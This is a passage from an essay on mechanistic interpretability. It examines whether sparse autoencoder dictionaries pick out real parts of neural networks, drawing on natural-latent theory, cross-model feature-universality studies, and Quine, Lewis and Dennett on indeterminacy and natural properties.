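Uniqueness disappears when the errors are larger. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are yes-or-no variables that agree 90% of the time. X₁ satisfies mediation exactly but has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, while a constant satisfies redundancy exactly but has a mediation error of 0.53 bits. The two are about equally close to being natural latents, yet X₁ carries a full bit of information and the constant carries none. This system has no exact natural latent, because that would require X₁ and X₂ to share some quantity without error and be otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate.

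The theorem also doesn't prove the natural abstraction hypothesis. Bob's variable must contain the information in Alice's, but that information may be in a complicated form, and Bob may have no separate concept for it. Wentworth and Lorell expect that learners with limited capacity will represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, but they offer this as an intuition.

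The freedom to relabel is a more serious limitation for choosing a dictionary. A color and a shape together carry the same information as one of the nine color-shape combinations, so if one description is a natural latent, the other is too. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose between separate latents for "blue" and "square" and a single latent for blue squares.

Which properties are redundant also depends on how the system is divided into parts, and the analyst still has to choose that division. If the parts are small patches of a bicycle in a photograph, we can tell the bicycle's color from almost any patch but not its shape, so only color is redundant.

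### Kinds of agreement

Whether separately trained networks agree is an empirical question, and they could agree in several ways. They may have a similar overall geometry, so that inputs close together in one are close together in the other. They may share subspaces, or their dictionaries may contain the same individual latents.

Agreement between networks would single out a dictionary only if it extended to individual latents. Matching geometry and subspaces is not enough, because these are identical when a network is compared with itself, yet Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds can still differ in many of their latents, even when those latents span roughly the same subspace.

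The geometry of two networks' representations can be similar in a stronger or weaker sense. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The main evidence is that an image's nearest neighbors in a vision model overlap with its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model, and that this overlap grows as models improve.

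Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that sharing neighbors is a weak form of agreement. If three inputs lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model and 1, 4 and 9 in another, their order is the same but the distances differ. They also found that correcting one similarity score for chance changed its trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 models. They attribute the reversal to applying the correction to the best-matching pair of layers, and conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

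### Matching latents after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the geometry of latents from different models. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it best on the same text. Cosine similarity between decoder directions isn't meaningful across models, because the directions have no common axes and often differ in their number of dimensions.

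They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose features had no keyword in common among their five most strongly activating tokens, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. This usually left 10–30% of the pairs.

They compared the decoder directions of these pairs in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well linear combinations of one model's coordinates match those of the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model and checks whether the distances have a similar rank order in both models. The baseline was the same latents paired at random.

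For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. A linear map therefore aligns the two sets of latents fairly well, but the distances between latents agree only weakly across the models. For a late layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, SVCCA was only 0.3, even though the filters had kept just 7% of the pairs.

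Groups of latents for related concepts were also more alike than expected by chance. The table gives SVCCA scores, with scores for random pairings within each group in brackets.

| Concept group | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
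| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

The result for countries in the Gemma models wasn't statistically significant, and some groups had only 20 to 35 latents.

The filters select latents that are active on similar tokens, not those with similar directions, so the high scores aren't circular. But the scores cover only about the best-matched fifth of each dictionary, and they reflect differences between dictionaries as well as between networks. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA for the same layer was only 0.376, though these SAEs had little training. On a one-layer model of children's stories, SAEs trained with two different seeds scored above 0.9.

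As a control, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-70M with SAEs for a copy with random weights, and found very little similarity. This shows that the trained network's latents have structure that the random network's latents don't have. To find out how much agreement comes from the text alone, they would need to compare two random networks with each other.

Lan and colleagues describe their finding as weak universality. In their view, language models learn similar features, but SAEs don't capture them consistently.

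### Training one dictionary on several networks

Another approach is to build the matching into the training. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one set of 6,144 latents on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Each model has its own encoder and its own decoder directions. At every training step, one randomly chosen model i encodes the images, and the loss adds up the errors in reconstructing all three models from that code:

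loss = Σⱼ ‖Aʲ − f(Aⁱ) Dʲ‖

Here Aʲ holds model j's activations, f(Aⁱ) is the code computed from model i, and Dʲ holds model j's decoder directions.

More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, though not necessarily on the same parts of the same images. On average, a latent active in one model was active in all three only 27–34% of the time, but the figure was 50–80% for roughly the 100 latents that contributed most to reconstruction. A few latents were active almost only in DINOv2, including some for converging perspective lines.

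Thasarathan and colleagues also checked whether these latents appear without joint training. They compared the decoder directions for each model with those of an SAE trained on that model alone. Cosine similarity exceeded 0.5 for 23% of the latents for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. They infer that joint training finds concepts that separate training can miss. But the joint loss rewards latents that help reconstruct several models' activations, so the unmatched latents could also be a product of the objective. The right baseline is the disagreement between two SAEs trained separately on the same model, which would also differ to some extent.

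Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did something similar with four language models of one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Their dictionary has 32,768 latents, with 128 active at a time, and explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained separately. When the active latents were selected for each model separately, an average of 59 of the 128 were the same across all four.

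For a typical latent, 31.5 of the 50 tokens that activated it most were the same in all four models. When SAEs were trained separately and matched afterwards, the figure was 13.5. Chance would produce almost no overlap, so even the separately trained SAEs have something in common.

Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages much of the extra agreement. In an earlier set-up, they removed the part of the loss that makes each model's code reconstruct the other models. Average reconstruction of each model from its own code fell only from 94.5% to 94.3% of what separate SAEs achieve, but the overlap in strongest tokens fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct the same four networks almost equally well and still differ greatly in how universal their latents look.

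In a later, more independent test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary, which had been learned from four networks, and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a fifth, Hunyuan-1.8B. The result reconstructed Hunyuan slightly better than the model's own SAE did, so the dictionary also works for a network that played no part in building it. Other dictionaries may work as well. Three training runs with different seeds had explained variances within 0.003 of each other, but dictionaries with quite different latents can have values that close.

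Latents that respond to the same text may still affect the output differently. Across pairs of models, scores for how strongly a shared latent affects the output had an average correlation of only 0.48. A formula from Suvorikova and colleagues helps explain how this can happen for two latents in the same network. If the later layers are linear, the similarity of the latents' effects equals the similarity of their activity multiplied by the cosine between the changes they make to the output. Two latents that are always active together can therefore have unrelated effects.

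### Convergence under shared conditions

These networks have much in common besides the world their training data describes. The Pythia models learned from the same text, and the three vision models are all transformers. Ognev and colleagues used models from four families, but all four are transformers of similar size, and the dictionary's training text was English web pages. Even a much more varied collection of training data would consist of text people wrote and pictures people took.

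The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) turns this objection into an alternative to natural abstractions. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both need to swim fast. But squid hunt in the same water and look very different, because the shape also depends on having a backbone. Learners might likewise reach the same concepts only when they have similar data, goals and architectures.

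In the essay's main example, ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Classifiers designed to give consistent answers at several resolutions are harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them make sense to people. For instance, the change that turns a cloud into a mountain for such a classifier adds a dark outline and leaves the white areas as snow. Agreement with human concepts therefore depended partly on a design choice, and ordinary photographs didn't reveal the difference between the two kinds of classifier. The dictionary comparisons have the same weakness, because they measure agreement on ordinary text and images.

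One reader replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and use few resources, are nearly universal. This is plausible for concepts such as solid objects, but harder to believe of every latent in a dictionary of 32,768. The experiments can't settle the disagreement, because both hypotheses predict that similar networks trained on similar data will agree. Comparing networks with different senses and goals would be a better test.

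Another reader objected that clusters depend on the chosen coordinates, since colors that are close together in one color system can be far apart in another. A defender of natural abstractions answered that the theory avoids this problem by using information instead of distance. If we smoothly distort a mixture of two groups until no clusters are visible, we can still recover the two groups. But this property makes the theory less useful for choosing a dictionary. A dictionary is a list of directions, and such a distortion would change or destroy the directions without changing the natural latents.

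### Testing latents against the two conditions

No published experiment appears to have tested whether dictionary latents satisfy mediation and redundancy. The two parts could be the activations of two networks, but if different inputs always produce different activations, the natural latent is the input itself. This is because either network's activations identify the input, and once the input is known, the two networks' activations share no further information. By the theorem, any other natural latent is a relabeling of the input.

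Two halves of a document would make better parts. A latent for French text would satisfy redundancy, because either half is usually enough to identify the language, but it would fail mediation, because the halves also share a topic and an author. The Gemma latent for the word "short" would fail redundancy, because you can rarely tell from one half of a document whether a particular word appears in the other.

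The variable most likely to come close to meeting both conditions would combine the language, topic, author and everything else the halves share. The theorem does not show how to split that variable into separate latents. Dividing the text differently might help. For example, two documents by the same author on different topics still share a style. The analyst would then have to decide which divisions to use.

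## Whether a criterion can be more than a convention

Every criterion so far has left some choices to the analyst. Networks may have true parts that the criteria are too weak to find, or there may be nothing more to find beyond a certain point. Philosophers have argued over the same question about translation.

### Rabbits and rabbit stages

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist tries the word as a question in many situations and finds that speakers agree when a rabbit seems to be present and disagree otherwise. As a whole sentence, "Gavagai" therefore means roughly "There's a rabbit".

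This doesn't settle whether the word refers to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief stages in a rabbit's life, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as the one an hour ago. If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems to mean a rabbit, because a stage doesn't last an hour. But the linguist first has to decide which foreign expression means "is the same as". The speaker would also say yes if "gavagai" meant a rabbit stage and that expression meant "is a stage of the same animal as". A change in one entry of the translation manual makes up for a change in another. Quine concludes that two complete manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still give incompatible translations of countless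 sentences.

In practice, linguists choose "rabbit" because they assume that short words go with conspicuous whole objects. Quine objects to this rule only if someone mistakes it for a law about how speakers behave. A preference for sparse codes may be the same kind of rule. It gives an analyst a reason to write (1, 1) as one latent instead of two, but it isn't itself evidence that the network has a part corresponding to that latent.

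In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine complained that readers had made too much of his rabbit example. The sentence "Gavagai" has a definite translation, so the example shows at most that the reference of a term is unsettled. His argument that the translation of whole sentences is indeterminate starts from physics, where he thinks two theories can contradict each other and still fit all possible observations. We could adopt one of them and translate a foreign physicist as believing either. If both translations were equally simple, our choice would depend on which one we happened to find first.

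The narrower claim about terms fits dictionaries more closely. Two dictionaries can represent the same activation vector and differ only in how they divide it into parts, just as the translations agree on the whole sentence and differ only on its terms. If two training runs divide the same plane differently, the random seed determines which division an analyst finds first.

### A fact we can't learn, or no fact

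In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore explains a distinction that Quine relies on. Two accounts can contradict each other and still both fit all possible evidence. If some fact makes one of them true, the choice between them is underdetermined, and there is a right answer even though no evidence reveals it. If no fact does, the choice is indeterminate. One theory might give the universe a center and another might not, with different geometries that let both fit the evidence. Quine counts such cases as underdetermined. He counts the reference of words as indeterminate, because he thinks two translation manuals can agree with all the physical facts and still differ on what a word refers to.

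In most sciences, when two theories fit the evidence equally well, it is hard to tell whether some fact we can't observe would decide between them or no such fact exists. By contrast, an analyst can read every weight of a trained network, record every activation, and run the network again with any change. If two dictionaries stay tied after every possible test, hidden data can't be the reason, so the choice between them is indeterminate.

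Here is a tie of that kind. Suppose one part of a network computes two numbers, h = (h₁, h₂), from its input x, and the rest of the network uses them only through a linear map:

h = Bx, y = Ah

For any rotation R, a second analyst can use the coordinates h′ = Rh and write the same computation as

y = (AR⁻¹)(RB)x

If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the first analyst describes an intervention as adding 1 to h₁, and the second describes the same intervention as adding 0.71 to both h′₁ and h′₂. They predict the same y for every input and every intervention. As with the two manuals, a change in one place (RB) makes up for a change in another (AR⁻¹). The descriptions conflict only if someone adds that h₁ is one of the network's real parts and h′₁ isn't. A computer may store h₁ and not h′₁, but here that makes no difference to what the network computes. A ReLU applied to h₁ and h₂ would favor the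 first description, because it acts on those particular coordinates.

Ties like this are rarer than they look, because analysts have seldom run every test that could break them. Dolan (1967) made a similar objection to Quine, arguing that Quine's criteria for a good translation manual leave out much of the relevant evidence. The drawing network's animal and attribute dictionaries are tied on the training data, but asking the network to draw a furry frog could separate them.

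Even if all the data is accessible, nobody can examine all of it. GPT-2 can receive about 6 × 10⁶⁰¹ different texts of 128 tokens, and two dictionaries might differ only on a text that nobody will ever try. That difference would still be a fact, though nobody is likely to learn it.

### Where the analogy with translation fails

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies Quine's "gavagai" example to neural networks. An image classifier may label snowy landscapes as wolves because every wolf in its training photos stood in snow. Demichelis compares the classifier to the linguist who can't tell what "gavagai" refers to, and concludes that the hope of making such algorithms fully explicable is futile.

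The example seems to support a more hopeful conclusion, that tests on the trained network can settle whether the label goes with wolves or snow even though the training photos don't. An experimenter can show the classifier a wolf on grass and then an empty snowy field, and see which one it labels as a wolf.

Quine's linguist also works under a restriction that interpretability researchers don't accept. Quine says that looking inside a speaker's head would be inappropriate even if it were feasible, because the linguist studies the usage that speakers share, not how one person's nerves happen to be connected. Interpretability researchers do study how a particular network is connected, so they want to distinguish between two networks that give the same outputs by different steps, which Quine's linguist would treat as equivalent.

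Quine later argued that learning more about the brain wouldn't remove the problem, because we can expect a physical difference behind every real difference between mental states, but not behind every difference we can put into words. The rotated coordinates support his view, since nothing in the computation corresponds to the choice between them. But interventions settle many other cases. Setting one neuron to zero, for example, distinguishes the hand-built XOR network from the lookup table that imitates it.

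So the amount of indeterminacy has to be found case by case. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* argues that the indeterminacy of translation is also a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not high. For dictionaries, the degree may vary between latents, and how often a latent recurs across training seeds is a rough guide to it.

### Four complaints about arbitrariness

People who call a criterion arbitrary may have quite different complaints in mind, some of them more serious than others.

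One complaint is that someone has to choose a setting, such as the sparsity penalty λ. The choice does little harm if the same latents appear over a wide range of values. A fact about the network might also determine the setting, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hoped when they looked for the correct L0.

A criterion may also depend on a data set or, like description length, on a code, and still be objective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but its speed relative to the road is an objective fact. A claim that a dictionary is best can be objective in the same way if it specifies the data, as in "best for English web text." Dependence on a code is harder to defend. There is often a good reason to care about particular data, such as the text a model will process, but analysts tend to choose codes for convenience.

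The most serious complaint against a criterion is that it has no connection to the network. Minimizing the sum of squared weights has this problem, and so would choosing the dictionary whose labels come first in the alphabet. More precision or more data wouldn't fix either rule.

Finally, a criterion may depend on what the analyst wants to do, but once that purpose is fixed, the question of which decomposition to choose can still have an objective answer. Suppose an analyst wants to change the color of the object represented in the network with three colors and three shapes. With separate latents for colors and shapes, the analyst needs six rules, one for each change from one color to another. With nine latents for the combinations, the analyst needs 18, because each rule has to be repeated for every shape.

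A second analyst wants to know what sets off an alarm that responds only to blue squares. The dictionary of combinations has a single latent for blue squares, while the other dictionary represents them with two latents active together. Each analyst's question has a right answer that doesn't depend on taste. The analysts prefer different dictionaries, but they needn't disagree about anything in the network.

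A purpose such as "understanding the network" is too vague to determine which of the two dictionaries is better until someone specifies what the understanding is for. Even then, both dictionaries can serve a precise purpose equally well.

### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis offered a way to resist Quine's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that for any set of actual and possible things, there is a property that exactly those things have. Even 1,000 inputs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) subsets, and the property corresponding to each subset is a candidate for what a latent detects.

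In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis argued that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* traces how this distinction became central to his thinking about language in the 1980s. On this view, a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on how natural the candidate meanings are. So "tiger" means tigers, not animals that look like tigers from a distance, even if people's use of the word fits both about equally well.

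If that is right, an interpretation of a latent could be correct for a similar reason. A latent that has been active on every French text so far fits both "French" and "French, or exactly 907 tokens long". Preferring "French" would be more than a habit, because French is the more natural property whether or not anyone prefers it.

Some philosophers deny that any properties are objectively more natural than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes their view that we mistake our own concerns and purposes for differences in the world. Even if Lewis was right, his proposal doesn't provide a test for choosing between dictionaries. Suppose there are three colors and three shapes. If the colors and shapes are basic, "blue square" is a combination of two properties. If the nine combinations are basic, "blue" is more complex, since it means "blue square, blue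 circle or blue triangle". Lewis would reply that only one of these starting points is natural, but an analyst would still need to find out which.

It is also unclear whether the parts should be natural to the network or to the world. A latent that copies one neuron is simple in terms of the network but may be very hard to describe in terms of the text, while a latent for French may be the reverse. Naturalness in the world favors the French latent, but explaining the mechanism might require the one that copies a neuron.

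### Patterns that save bits

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a milder realism, in which a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than listing every data point. He illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots. Each picture starts with the same row of black and white squares, and some share of the dots is then flipped at random. To send a picture, we can describe the squares once and then list the flipped dots. The table shows how many bits an ideal code needs for that list, compared with 900 bits for sending every dot separately.

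| Share of dots flipped | Bits for the list | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Describing the squares also takes some bits, so the real savings are slightly smaller. At 50%, nothing of the pattern is left to use.

Two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other more detailed with fewer. For Dennett, both patterns are real if describing the data with either one takes fewer bits than the raw data. When two interpretations do equally well, he thinks no deeper fact could decide between them, and observers can choose the one that suits their purposes. By this standard, a small dictionary and a large one trained on the same activations can both describe real patterns, and it is a mistake to ask which is the real one.

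This standard may count too many patterns as real, since almost any data set has many that save a few bits. Dennett's example of a worthless abstraction suggests a further requirement. He defines his lost sock center as the center of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as the Earth's center of gravity, but only the center of gravity helps anyone predict anything. Similarly, a latent should both shorten a record of past activations and help predict what the network will do, including after an intervention. The requirement to help with prediction excludes the XOR lookup table.

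### Joints, levels and tacit knowledge

Sharkey and colleagues still hope for something stronger than several useful patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that Sharkey and colleagues' review of open problems uses Plato's image of carving at the joints, which suggests that there is one natural way to divide a network.

A good argument that a criterion can be more than a convention is that some networks, such as the hand-built XOR network and the small sparse network trained on children's stories, clearly have natural divisions between their parts. Identifying these divisions needn't be a matter of taste, because an analyst can measure whether changing one part alters how the others work. But designers gave both networks their clearly separated parts, so they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces such clear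 divisions.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as a single step in one explanation and as the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither level is more real. Likewise, feature splitting isn't necessarily a failure, because "dog" and the separate breeds can both be useful units. Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best choice to vary with the research question.

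This argument is strongest when one decomposition refines another. Ion channels explain how a neuron fires, so accounts at the two levels are compatible. Two dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds don't explain each other, so appealing to levels of explanation doesn't make both of them right. The view also doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. A dictionary that predicts interventions badly fails by its standard too, so in practice people who hold this view and people who believe in natural joints would reject many of the same dictionaries.

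Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether any dictionary can completely describe a network. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts both that everything a network computes with is such a direction and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. If both were true, a long enough list of latents would describe the whole network.

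The second assumption is doubtful even for familiar words, since "dog" could be one simple concept or a compound of many breeds. A network might also use a variable like the loop counter in a computer program, which has a definite function but doesn't correspond to anything in the input or output. An analyst who labels latents by reading the text that activates them would probably miss such a variable.

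Smith's argument against the first assumption comes from Dennett's earlier work on knowledge that a system has without storing it as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero might choose move A over move B because a search 200 moves deep found better positions after A. The program acts on the knowledge that A is better, but the reasons may not be stored anywhere inside it. There is still a fact about how it chose the move, but that fact is about the whole search, so a better criterion for choosing directions wouldn't reveal it.

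The tree search example shows only what is possible, since Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. In a later review, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", but the evidence seems more mixed. Smith had cited the circle of weekdays as a concept that doesn't fit separate one-dimensional features, but later experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest that the days may be seven separate points. Smith also knew of no toy model in which a well-tuned SAE settled on the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since shown an SAE doing so when the L0 is right, though only with perpendicular features.

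### Does choosing a criterion require another criterion?

Suppose reproducibility favors one dictionary and faithfulness favors another. To choose between them, an analyst needs a reason to give one criterion more weight. That reason looks like a further criterion, which needs its own reason, and so on. If the chain has to stop somewhere, the stopping point may seem to be a convention.

The regress doesn't arise when one dictionary does better on every measure considered. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the fully trained SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder on explained variance, both probing tasks and causal editing. Anyone who cares about any of these four measures should prefer it, however they weight them.

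The SAE with the soft-frozen decoder did slightly better than the trained SAE on causal editing, but the trained SAE led by much more on the other three measures. If those three count equally, causal editing would have to count about 32 times as much as each of them to reverse the choice. An analyst can often check in this way whether a disagreement about weights would change the choice. The result still depends on which measures someone chose to include.

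The regress isn't special to dictionaries, which might also help. Physicists choose between theories partly by simplicity, and they can't justify that preference without relying on other standards. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine often compared science to a boat that its crew must rebuild piece by piece while staying afloat. Researchers can question any one standard while relying on the rest, as Chanin did in the audit of SAEBench.

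But Quine thought that translation is worse off than physics. Physicists always work within some theory, which stays fixed most of the time, while no single translation manual is fixed in that way when we ask what a foreigner means. Interpretability is somewhere in between. Researchers broadly agree on what counts as a successful intervention, but not on what a feature is, so they have more to rely on for comparing dictionaries by their effects than for deciding which latents are features.

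Networks with known parts offer another way to stop the regress. If a criterion selects dictionaries that miss those parts, researchers have evidence against it that doesn't depend on ranking another criterion above it. Reconstruction failed one such test when L0 was too low, and transcoders did better than SAEs in another. Applying these results to a large language model assumes that its parts resemble those of the test network. That assumption could be wrong, but it isn't a convention, and researchers can test it further by building larger, less tidy networks whose parts they know.
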